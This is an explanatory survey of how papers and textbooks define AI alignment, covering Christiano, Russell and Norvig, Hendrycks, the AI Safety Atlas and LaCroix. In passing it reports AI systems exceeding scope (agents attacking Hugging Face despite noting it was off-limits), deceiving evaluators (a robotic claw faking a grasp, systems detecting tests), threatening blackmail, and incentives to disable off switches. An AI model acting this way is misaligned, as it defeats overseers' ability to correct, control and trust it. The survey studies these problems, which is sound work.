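# How academic surveys and textbooks define AI alignment

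## What a definition of alignment has to settle

AI alignment is research that tries to get artificial intelligence systems to act as people want, or as the systems should. The field covers video recommenders, chatbots and hypothetical machines more capable than any human. Researchers in the field have not agreed on a definition. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a long survey by Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), says that "there's no consensus on the definition of AI alignment", and *AI Alignment*, another by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), says that "There is not a universally accepted definition". Shen and colleagues add that people use "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably, and that many other key terms are just as unsettled.

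People use "aligned" to judge particular systems. When a company calls its new model aligned, outsiders cannot check the claim until they know what the company means by the word. A disputed definition can therefore be a bigger problem here than in other fields. Biologists, for example, still disagree about what a species is, but they can continue their research.

### Where the word came from

The concern behind AI alignment is older than the term. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described it in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* printed the next spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Checkers programs could already learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener worried that a machine may finish its task long before anyone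 understands how it is doing it, so that criticism comes too late. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games whose rules for winning do not match what the country actually wants may win under those rules while losing the country. Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". The article does not mention alignment, but later writers have read it as describing the same problem, and an essay published by OpenMind quotes the passage as a description of "a failure of value alignment".

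The modern wording dates from November 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell wrote that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and called the task the value alignment problem: making an AI system's objectives or conduct agree with human values. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the shorter phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, in research on keeping very advanced systems from taking control away from people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies such systems, was an early user of the phrase, in Yudkowsky's Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016) and in a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Alignment for Advanced Machine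 Learning Systems* (2016). The later spread has been reconstructed by one contributor to *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, who traces it through a newsletter and a dedicated forum in 2018 to Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* in 2020, and who also mentions a 2002 paper on "value alignment" that hardly anyone cited. By 2020, university groups and company laboratories were using the phrase for problems of their own.

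### Agents, policies, rewards and human feedback

Four technical terms recur in the definitions. One is "agent", which means a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent because its sensors detect dirt and walls, and its wheels and brushes respond. A chatbot is also an agent, whose surroundings are the conversation and whose actions are its replies.

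A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. For the vacuum cleaner, it might be "go forward over dirt, turn left at a wall". In a large modern system, training produces the rule, which is spread across the numerical settings of a neural network, and people cannot simply read it from those settings.

A reward function assigns each situation a number that measures how good it is. For the vacuum cleaner, this might be the number of clean floor tiles. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. Problems arise from what the function leaves out. A policy that smashes a vase on the way to a dirty corner scores as well as one that steers round it, because the function counts only clean tiles. Russell described the general problem in 2014. When a system optimises over *n*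 variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. For example, the tile-counting function ignores noise, so running the motor at full power at three in the morning doesn't reduce the reward.

Writing a reward function for a good conversation is much harder than counting tiles. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the difficulty by learning the function from people's choices, in three steps:

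1. People compare answers. Asked about a headache that will not go away, a chatbot gives one reply that suggests painkillers and another that also explains when to see a doctor, and most raters pick the second.
2. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict such choices and to give any answer a score.
3. They then adjust the chatbot, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers that score highly.

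Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers drift away from those of the original model. Shen and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the chatbot may learn to produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly. This can happen because the third step maximises a prediction of the raters' approval, which can differ from their actual approval, and the raters may themselves approve of the wrong things.

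### Five questions for any definition

"Aligned" is like "parallel" in that it needs two things to relate. Jha and colleagues put this formally: alignment is a binary relation between some *x* and some *y*, and whoever speaks of AI alignment owes an account of both. Three further questions decide how much a definition tells anyone in practice. That makes five:

1. What is aligned?
2. With what? The answer is the alignment target: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests, values or something else.
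3. Who is the principal, meaning the person or group whose wishes or values the system is meant to serve?
4. Is alignment all-or-nothing, or a matter of degree?
5. What evidence would show that a system is aligned?

A case that Jha and colleagues mention shows why the first two need separate answers. A recommender system that picks the items people are most likely to click on, as its designers intended, is aligned with the designers' wishes. Critics call such systems misaligned because they judge them by broader social values, such as cohesion or truthfulness. These verdicts are compatible because they use different targets. They may also differ in *x*, since the designers are judging a piece of software, while many of the critics are judging the software together with its millions of users and its effects on them. Jha and colleagues think that researchers disagree about *x* more often than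 they notice, and they sort the field into three rival ideals partly on that basis.

Even for a single chatbot, *x* could be its answers, its policy as a whole, or whatever objective training has instilled in it. A chatbot might answer politely and accurately only because such answers score well with its raters. Its answers may then match what people want even if its objective does not, and a definition that covers only outputs leaves out the objective.

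Many definitions leave the principal unclear, usually by saying only "human". Ji and colleagues point out that this word can mean anything from one individual to the whole of humanity. The passing definitions that Jha and colleagues collect from recent papers disagree: one refers to human values in general, another to the goals and values that a system's designers have in mind, and a third to the norms of an application's user community. MIRI's own documents also differ. A footnote in the 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* suggests that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, since the institute would not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines. Two years later, Taylor and colleagues asked how to make a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators", a far smaller group that might include criminals.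 Perhaps they only wanted a more tractable problem, but a system aligned with its operators' interests could still be badly misaligned with those of sentient beings in general.

A definition has to settle whether alignment comes in degrees. Ji and colleagues treat it as if it does, describing a cycle of training and checking that developers repeat to obtain "increasingly aligned AI systems" until the level of alignment is sufficient. Somebody then has to choose what level is sufficient. Russell's "provably aligned" suggests a yes or a no, because a theorem either holds or does not (although one could also prove that a system never falls more than a certain distance short of its target). In a later essay for the website Edge, Russell raised a difficulty for treating alignment as a matter of degree, writing that we do not yet understand how much the risk from small errors in value alignment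 grows as decision-making improves. If it grows steeply, a slight mismatch that is harmless in a vacuum cleaner could be disastrous in a system that runs a power grid. A high score for alignment would then be a poor guide to safety unless one also knew how capable the system was.

What counts as evidence of alignment depends heavily on what has to be aligned. If only outputs have to be aligned, testers can sample outputs and judge them, and their main worry is whether the sample was wide enough. If the objective has to be aligned, good behaviour may prove very little. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent learned to run through levels and reach a coin at the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In the original levels, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end had produced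 the same behaviour, so no amount of testing on those levels could have distinguished them.

Tests are less reliable if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Ji and colleagues recount a case from simulated evolution in which the evolving programs came to distinguish the test environment from the ordinary one, and reproduced more slowly in the test. They therefore also want evidence from tools that examine the concepts and mechanisms inside a neural network. Wiener recognized a version of the problem in 1960. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the brain receives no signal about where the legs are. The operators of a fast machine are in a similar position if they have a working off switch but can't tell when to press it.

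### The technical question and the normative question

The distinction between technical and normative questions applies to all five. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made it central to an influential account of alignment. The technical question is how to make a system follow a given target, and the normative question is which target it should follow, and whose.

The technical and normative problems can each be hard without the other. To illustrate the technical problem, Yudkowsky imagined engineers who could specify any preferences in exact formal terms for an agent of unlimited intelligence and power. He asked whether they would know how to make it put a single strawberry on a plate without doing any harm. Hardly anyone has moral objections to moving a strawberry, so the difficulty is in getting that result without unwanted side effects. The normative problem would remain even if engineers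 could build a system that does precisely what its principal intends. Somebody would still have to decide whether the principal is the user, the company, the government or everyone, and what the system should do when they want different things. A better training method will not answer those questions. Shen and colleagues face the same problem when they ask whether developers should align a system with all cultures and societies or only some of them.

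Having machines learn values from people spares programmers from listing those values, but it leaves normative questions open. Russell's essay for Edge proposes something like this. A domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns to value tea. The proposal doesn't specify which household a robot should watch or what it should do about the owner's bad habits. Russell concedes that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and says the project would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector".

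The two questions are hard to separate in practice, and Jha and colleagues argue that conceptions of alignment that look technical often conceal normative disagreements. RLHF, for example, is a training method that doesn't itself specify an ethical view, but a developer who uses it has to choose raters, tell them what counts as a good answer, and decide what to do when they disagree. Each of those decisions helps determine whose judgement the chatbot will match.

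## Alignment as trying to do what a person wants

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, proposed an influential definition of alignment in an April 2018 post, *Clarifying AI alignment*. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition leaves open whose judgement an AI system should match. Researchers usually call this intent alignment. Christiano used that name when he restated the definition on the podcast AXRP in 2021, where his example of a typical misaligned system was one that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

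### Motive and competence

Christiano explains "trying" by comparing A to a human assistant doing their best for H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know H well enough to realise that H would mind one. Christiano would still call this assistant aligned, because the word describes only the assistant's motives. Learning more about H or the world would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned. Christiano acknowledges that an aligned AI could build an unaligned one by accident, so alignment in this sense doesn't guarantee safety.

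Suppose Maria, a graduate student, tells an AI assistant to cancel Thursday's appointment with Dr Patel. Her calendar shows two appointments with a Dr Patel that day, one with her dentist and one with her thesis supervisor. The assistant remembers her complaining about the dentist, so it cancels that appointment. She meant the one with her supervisor, who waits an hour for her, and she loses a dental appointment that took two months to get. The assistant misunderstood the request and failed at the task, but by Christiano's definition it is still aligned with Maria because it was trying to do what she wanted.

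Suppose the assistant had understood that Maria meant the supervisor, but cancelled the dentist because that took a single click and its training had rewarded it for finishing quickly. Maria would see the same result, but this assistant would be misaligned. It would be misaligned even if the one-click cancellation had been the supervisor's and Maria had got what she wanted.

### Two readings of "what H wants"

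Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase like "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, there is a particular thing H wants, and A is trying to do it. On the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to do whatever H wants, but may be wrong about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned if it goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, even if H prefers oranges. Maria's assistant is also aligned on this reading, but not on the *de re* reading, because it was trying to cancel the dentist appointment, which Maria didn't want.

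Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an AI trying to do what a person wants needs something like a hypothesis about what that person wants, and has to act on it. Wanting the same things as the person isn't enough. An AI that wanted apples for its own reasons would suit someone who loves apples well, but it would go on collecting them after that person stopped liking them. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes overlook this difference between intent alignment and shared values.

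An aligned assistant will also sometimes ask H what they want. Christiano says it should decide whether to ask by estimating how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. Maria's assistant probably should have asked which Dr Patel she meant. But if it sincerely judged that she would rather not be bothered, its failure to ask was another error of competence.

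### Why Christiano kept the definition narrow

Christiano accepts that a broader definition, or the *de re* reading, would be defensible, but rejects both because they bring in many further problems, such as correcting an AI's moral and psychological errors. Christiano considers these problems much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe the approach as splitting the problem of getting good behaviour into first creating an agent that intends to do what a person wants, and then making it competent enough to succeed. They suggest that solving the first part might prevent the most damaging behaviour, because the agent's remaining errors would be mistakes rather than malice.

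That is plausible for small errors like Maria's, but less so for those of a very powerful system. A well-meaning AI could talk people into a false moral view, or give them new powers faster than their judgement can adapt. Critics of the post objected that Christiano had classed such urgent problems as "competence", which would make them look less important. Christiano later agreed that it is bad to use a definition to rank research, and defended the narrow sense only as a way to discuss different problems separately.

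### Judging behaviour instead of motive

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define the alignment problem by what the agent does. They ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". In their formal version, the user can communicate intentions to the agent, for example by demonstrating a task or scoring attempts at it, and a solution is any policy that behaves as the user intends.

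These definitions refer to intentions because a program can score well either by finding a brilliant solution or by cheating. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favour. Other programs have earned high scores by exploiting bugs in a simulator. Both behaviours are surprising and score well, but only the Go move is what the user wanted.

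This definition reverses two of the verdicts about Maria's assistant. The sincere assistant that cancelled the wrong appointment falls short in this case because it did not behave as she intended. The one that cancelled the right appointment meets the definition, even though it acted for the wrong reason. Competence also matters under this definition. Leike and colleagues write that a higher-performing agent may produce more unintended behaviour, but may also be more aligned because it is better at avoiding unsafe states. Christiano would describe the latter as an improvement in ability only. Jha and colleagues describe an even more demanding conception, which they call Task Reliability. It counts a system as misaligned to the extent that its outputs are in any respect worse than the most competent ones possible, so every wrong answer to an arithmetic problem would be a small failure of alignment.

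Leike and colleagues care about the agent's objective. They propose training the agent, as in RLHF, on a reward function learned from feedback, and they argue that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible.

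Kenton and colleagues, also at DeepMind, used both definitions, calling them behaviour alignment and intent alignment, and asked what changes for language agents, which can only produce text. They contrast these with "delegate agents", which act in the physical world on someone's behalf. A language agent has fewer ways of doing physical damage, but it can deceive and manipulate, and a sufficiently capable one might persuade the people guarding it to give it more access. It can also explain itself in words, which should make it easier to understand than a robot. But developers would have to give it incentives to explain itself truthfully. Asking an agent what it is trying to do would not settle whether it is aligned, because we wouldn't know whether to trust the answer. Kenton and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds of agent blurs once someone connects the text to equipment.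 Maria's assistant, for example, writes text that other software uses to cancel an appointment.

### Is the definition too general?

Shen and colleagues object that Christiano's definition is too general, because almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want. That claim holds only if "trying" means little more than "built for the purpose". The CoinRun agent's creators wanted it to get the coin, but it ran to the end of the level anyway. The *de dicto* reading excludes even more systems. On that reading, a simple spam filter isn't trying to do what its owner wants even when it works perfectly, because it has no hypothesis about what that is. Christiano says that for systems with very low capabilities, it may not be meaningful to ask whether they are aligned at all. If anything, the definition covers too few systems, though that matters less if, as Shen and colleagues also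 say, the term "AI alignment" mainly concerns highly capable agents.

### Do AI systems try to do anything?

The objection that "trying" presupposes motives is harder to answer. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and hopes that further research will reveal a more precise concept. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that researchers have worked on intention in AI since the 1980s without agreeing on a formal definition, and that a well-known textbook called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that artificial agents have no inherent values, only objective functions that people program.

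Researchers could perhaps keep the word "trying" without settling what goes on inside the machine. Kenton and colleagues, discussing a related problem, mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as an agent with an objective whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Maria's assistant would then count as trying to help her if that assumption predicts what it does across many requests, including those where a shortcut would be easier. This lets testers investigate motive, but it also brings the definition closer to that of Leike and colleagues. The remaining difference is that testers would look for the pattern behind the behaviour and would not count each failure against the system.

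Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure motive and competence separately in *ConflictBench*. They tested AI agents in 150 simulated emergencies and dilemmas, such as one in which the agent can prevent an explosion only by destroying its own system. One score records how often the agent reached a good outcome for the humans. The other records how often a GPT-5 judge, after reading the agent's reasoning and actions, decided that it had consistently put human interests first, whether or not it succeeded. Averaged over the three types of scenario, GPT-4o-mini, working from text alone, scored 35% on outcomes and 47% on alignment. So in at least 12% of cases, on that average, it failed to reach a good outcome even though the judge decided it had put human interests first.

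These scores depend on whether an agent's written reasoning reveals what drives it, and asking the agent directly has much the same problem. The benchmark also tests whether the agent serves human interests rather than what H wants. In some scenarios, the agent is assigned to keep industry supplied with power while homes face a life-threatening shortage, and an agent that faithfully served an operator who wanted this would score badly.

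### Who is H, and what does H want?

LaCroix also objects that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Christiano's definition refers to a person, H, but doesn't say who H should be. Because H is a variable, though, the definition does allow the same assistant to be aligned with Maria and misaligned with the university that pays for it. Leike and colleagues consider only one agent and one user, and explicitly set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. This is reasonable for a technical paper, but it leaves the claim "our model is aligned" incomplete until someone specifies H. As Evans and colleagues note in *Truthful AI* (2021), H may be somebody who wants to deceive other people.

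Even when it is clear who H is, it may be unclear what H wants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After a bad result, almost anyone can say that they never intended it. Maria, for example, might insist that she had obviously wanted the assistant to check with her first. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, and warns against inferring misalignment from harm alone, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident. Christiano would agree about accidents, and calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", but considers clarifying it part of the alignment problem. Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*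 (2020) that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty.

### How recent papers use the definition

Some papers adopt the definition almost unchanged. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls it sufficient for its analysis and leaves aside whose purposes should guide the machine. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a deliberately narrow version, on which an aligned system is one that tries to carry out the wishes of its "designers/users". This leaves open whose wishes take priority, though a user may ask for something the designers have forbidden. The paper also assumes that the future systems it discusses will have goals, and lets readers who doubt this treat it as a stipulation.

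Others keep Christiano's words and change the idea. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the phrase as a description of an agent's behaviour, and then turns to utility functions, which give each possible action a number for how desirable it is. Its strictest criterion is that the human's and the agent's numbers match for every action *y*:

*U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) = *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*)

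Maria's sincere assistant fails this test because it rated cancelling the dentist appointment higher than she did. An AI that ranked every action as she does, without trying to do what she wants, would pass. Under Christiano's definition, Maria's assistant is aligned and the other AI is not.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long paper from Google DeepMind, keeps the division between motive and competence but bases it on what the system knows. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. If an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, the paper classes that as a mistake, which is a separate category of risk. Much like Christiano, Shah and colleagues separate the two because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works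 well against mistakes, whereas a misaligned system is an adversary. However, they use "know" very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and it is doubtful whether a system with such a bias is *trying* to do anything wrong.

An incident from 2026 fits both versions. Großmann recounts that when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of them wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. If that message reflects what drove the agent, it had a correct hypothesis about what people wanted and acted against it.

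The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more in terms of behaviour. It calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. One of its examples is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user. The report counts this as misalignment because nobody had intended such outputs, a reason that doesn't depend on whether the chatbot was trying to do anything.

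In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) count getting AI systems to do what the user desires among the aims of existing, safety-focused alignment research, which they call "necessary but incomplete". They also want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, and imagine people asking a system to help them act on their deeper goals and not just their momentary wishes. For example, someone might want to skip the dentist on Thursday but also want healthy teeth at sixty. Whether helping them keep their teeth healthy goes beyond Christiano's definition depends on the word "wants", which Christiano has said stands for an idealisation that is hard to define.

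## How textbooks of AI, AI safety and AI ethics define the problem

Christiano's definition concerns what an AI system is trying to do, while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's concerns the earlier step of giving the system an objective. The fourth edition of their *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2021), the standard university textbook on AI, defines the value alignment problem as "achieving agreement between our true preferences and the objective we put into the machine".

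### Machines with a fixed objective

Russell and Norvig call the usual way of designing AI the "standard model". Engineers give a machine an objective and consider the machine good if its actions achieve that objective. Neighbouring fields work in much the same way. For example, control engineers minimise a cost function, and statisticians look for the decision rule with the smallest loss.

The standard model suits chess, because the rules define winning, but it suits a self-driving car less well. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a quicker journey, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how sharply it may brake before the passengers feel ill. Engineers who get this wrong in a simulator can correct the objective and start again, but they can't undo a collision on the road. Russell and Norvig expect mistakes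 of this kind to do more damage as machines become more capable. Even chess is safe only while the machine can't act beyond the board. A more intelligent machine might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power, which would be logical if winning were its only objective.

This definition requires the objective that people put in to match their true preferences, which can differ from anything they ask for. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, but he also wanted to eat. Researchers use "outer alignment" for a match between the training objective and what people want, and "inner alignment" for a match between that objective and what the trained system pursues. Russell and Norvig's definition covers only outer alignment, so it leaves out cases like the CoinRun agent, whose training objective did match its creators' preferences.

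A popular online encyclopedia cites the textbook for a different definition, under which a system is aligned if it advances its intended objectives. This definition applies to the system instead of the objective, so the CoinRun agent can count as misaligned. But it also replaces true preferences with intended objectives, so a system that gave Midas the gold he intended to get could count as aligned.

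Russell and Norvig also say that the machine's values must match "those of the human", in the singular. Critics have sometimes taken such language to mean that engineers will find one set of human values and install it everywhere. Russell rejected this reading when an editor raised it as an objection. His reply, printed in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, was that nobody he knows in alignment research believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into the machine. In the popular book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wants machines to learn each person's preferences separately. This leaves open what a machine should do when those preferences conflict.

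### Why the machine should be uncertain

Russell and Norvig want machines that pursue people's preferences without knowing for certain what those preferences are, and don't think the remedy is to write better objectives. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists three principles from *Human Compatible* that make this more precise: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell explains that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs, so engineers have to build machines that respond to them "whatever they are".

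The off switch gives the clearest argument for uncertainty about the objective. In slides for a talk, Russell points out that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. A robot that is unsure of the true human objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the human will press it only if that leads to a better outcome for the human, which is the robot's goal.

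*Human Compatible* includes a worked example. Robbie, a software assistant, is considering a hotel booking for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If Robbie simply books the room, the expected value is the average, 10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the booking and lets Harriet decide, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she switches Robbie off:

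0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Asking is worth more than acting, so Robbie has no reason to prevent Harriet from switching it off. This advantage comes entirely from Robbie's uncertainty. If Robbie were sure that the booking was worth 10 to her, it would gain nothing by asking. The argument also holds only if Harriet knows what is good for her better than Robbie does. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed the off button. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning turns the same idea into a game for two players, only one of whom knows what is valuable.

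In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell predicts that the standard model will become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications, and says that uncertain machines would be more robust, controllable and deferential. Under the new model, engineers no longer need to write down the correct objective, but they do need to build a machine that really has the first principle as its objective and find a sound way to infer preferences from behaviour. With current training methods, giving the machine that objective is a problem of inner alignment, which the textbook's definition of alignment leaves out.

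### Where alignment sits within safety

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calls alignment "a thorny concept to define" in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (first edition 2025). He offers a "relatively narrow" definition, under which AI systems are aligned if they follow "the goals or preferences of the entity that operates them". That entity may be a person, a company or an army.

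Hendrycks immediately lists the questions this leaves open: what to do when people's preferences conflict or give no clear recommendation, and whether a system should follow the preferences people state, the ones they would have under ideal conditions, or ethical principles. Hendrycks therefore splits alignment into control and machine ethics. Control means influencing the propensities of AI systems (how they tend to behave) and reducing the hazards they pose. Machine ethics means making those propensities beneficial to other individuals and to society. This split is close to Gabriel's division between technical and normative questions, though machine ethics here also includes the technical work of getting the chosen values into a machine.

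The book's section called "Alignment" is in a chapter on making a single AI system safe. It deals only with control, and covers deception and power-seeking but not bias. Machine ethics comes three chapters later and covers law, fairness, wellbeing, kinds of preference, and moral uncertainty.

The safety chapter treats monitoring and robustness as separate areas from alignment. Monitoring means finding out what a system is doing and what it can do. Robustness means resisting attacks and tricks, such as inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A fourth area, systemic safety, uses AI to defend society against dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. Hendrycks (2023), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, summarises an earlier paper with the same four areas. The reasoning comes from risk analysis, in which the damage from a flood, for example, depends on the flood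 itself, how many people are in its way and how well their houses withstand water. Hendrycks argues similarly that people can reduce their exposure to an AI hazard by monitoring it and can make models harder to attack, but should also make the systems themselves less hazardous, which is the purpose of alignment. The survey by Ji and colleagues, by contrast, counts robustness as one of the objectives of alignment.

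Hendrycks's placement of robustness matters because one of its main topics is proxy gaming, in which a system exploits the gap between what people want and the measurable stand-in they gave it. This is very nearly the problem Russell and Norvig call value alignment. In one case, a robotic claw was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching through a single camera rewarded it for succeeding. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Hendrycks introduces this example under robustness, as proxy gaming, and returns to it under alignment because the claw also deceived its evaluators, so the two areas evidently overlap.

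Hendrycks defines deception as causing a person to believe something false, with or without a motive. If a student asks a chatbot for the current price of petrol and gets last year's, the chatbot has deceived the student by accident. Christiano would call this a failure of competence rather than alignment. Hendrycks treats it as the mildest case of a problem that can make AI systems hard to control. The most dangerous case is a deceptively aligned system, which seeks high scores from its evaluators only so that it can later pursue a hidden goal. Hendrycks compares systems that detect they are being evaluated to Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests, ran cleanly during them, and polluted again afterwards.

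Hendrycks distinguishes understanding what others feel from being moved to help them, and observes that psychopaths are often very good at understanding feelings. An AI system could likewise model human preferences very well and use the model to manipulate people. Learning what people want therefore solves only part of the problem. Russell's first principle specifies the right motive, but engineers would still have to find out whether the machine they trained had acquired it.

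### Two meanings of "control"

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), divides the risks of AI into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Its *Definitions* section also calls alignment hard to define, then describes it as bringing a system's behaviour and decision-making into line with the "intentions, values, and goals" of the people who operate or design it. Misuse and systemic risks fall outside alignment. If an AI system faithfully helps a terrorist design a weapon, the harm is misuse, even though the system may be well aligned with its operator.

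The two safety textbooks define control differently. In the Atlas, control means restraining an AI system that acts against human interests, for instance by watching it, confining it or shutting it down. Alignment is supposed to prevent a divergence of preferences, and control deals with the consequences if one occurs anyway. The Atlas cites the research organisation Redwood Research, which has argued that monitoring may be enough to keep AI systems of roughly human ability in check, even if far more capable ones would have to be aligned. Hendrycks uses the word for a part of alignment. Suppose a company runs a model that it suspects of sabotage and has a second model check everything the first one writes. The Atlas would class this as control, an alternative to alignment. Hendrycks would class it as monitoring, and the company would have control only once it had changed the first model's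 tendency to commit sabotage.

The Atlas also uses more than one definition of alignment. In the chapter on risks, CeSIA credits Christiano with defining alignment as building machines that try to do what we want, "or what we ought to want them to do". With the quoted words included, many cases would be classified differently. For example, harm from a machine that faithfully helped the terrorist would also count as misalignment, because the machine would be doing what its operator wants but hardly what anyone ought to want. The summary of the same chapter describes misalignment as AI systems failing "in unintended ways", which seems broad enough to include ordinary malfunctions. The chapters may simply be inconsistent, since Segerie (2024) last updated *Strategies*, which contains the list of terms, in May 2024, and other authors worked on other chapters.

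In practice, the Atlas teaches a wider notion of alignment research than Hendrycks's section on alignment does. *AI Safety Atlas*, a funding appeal on Manifund, lists misspecification, misgeneralisation and scalable oversight as the alignment challenges that get their own chapters. Misspecification is Russell and Norvig's problem of the wrong objective, and misgeneralisation is what happened to the CoinRun agent. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer judge. According to the appeal, more than 400 students used the Atlas in its first six months.

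### Alignment as delegation

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, approaches the problem from economics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) is LaCroix's textbook for several disciplines, and it grew out of a compulsory course for computer science undergraduates. LaCroix's paper *Relative Principals*, written for a conference in June 2026, sets out the same theory more briefly.

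In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out on the principal's behalf. Take a client and a lawyer who bills by the hour. The client wants the case over quickly, while the lawyer earns more if it drags on. If the client could see how many hours the case really needed, and could prove it to a court, this conflict would do little harm, because their contract could cover those hours and no others. The trouble comes from what the client doesn't know. Economists distinguish three forms of it:

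- Adverse selection: before signing, the client can't tell a good lawyer from a bad one.
- Moral hazard: after signing, the client can't see whether the lawyer is working or padding the bill.
- Non-verifiability: the client may see that the work was poor and still be unable to prove it to anyone else.

Missing information can also do harm without any conflict of interest. A lawyer who wants what is best for the client may accept a settlement that the client would have refused. LaCroix therefore writes that in economics, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. With AI, however, a mismatch of objectives can cause trouble on its own, because nobody can specify an objective function completely and correctly.

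LaCroix's "structural definition" follows from this. The value alignment problem can arise whenever a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent and either the agent's objective function is misaligned with the true objective of the principal or principals, or "there are informational asymmetries between the principal and the agent". LaCroix counts the number and variety of principals as a further source of trouble, so misalignment can vary along three axes, called objectives, information and principals. The paper's main example is predictive policing, in which a police department uses software forecasts of where crime will happen to decide where to send patrols.

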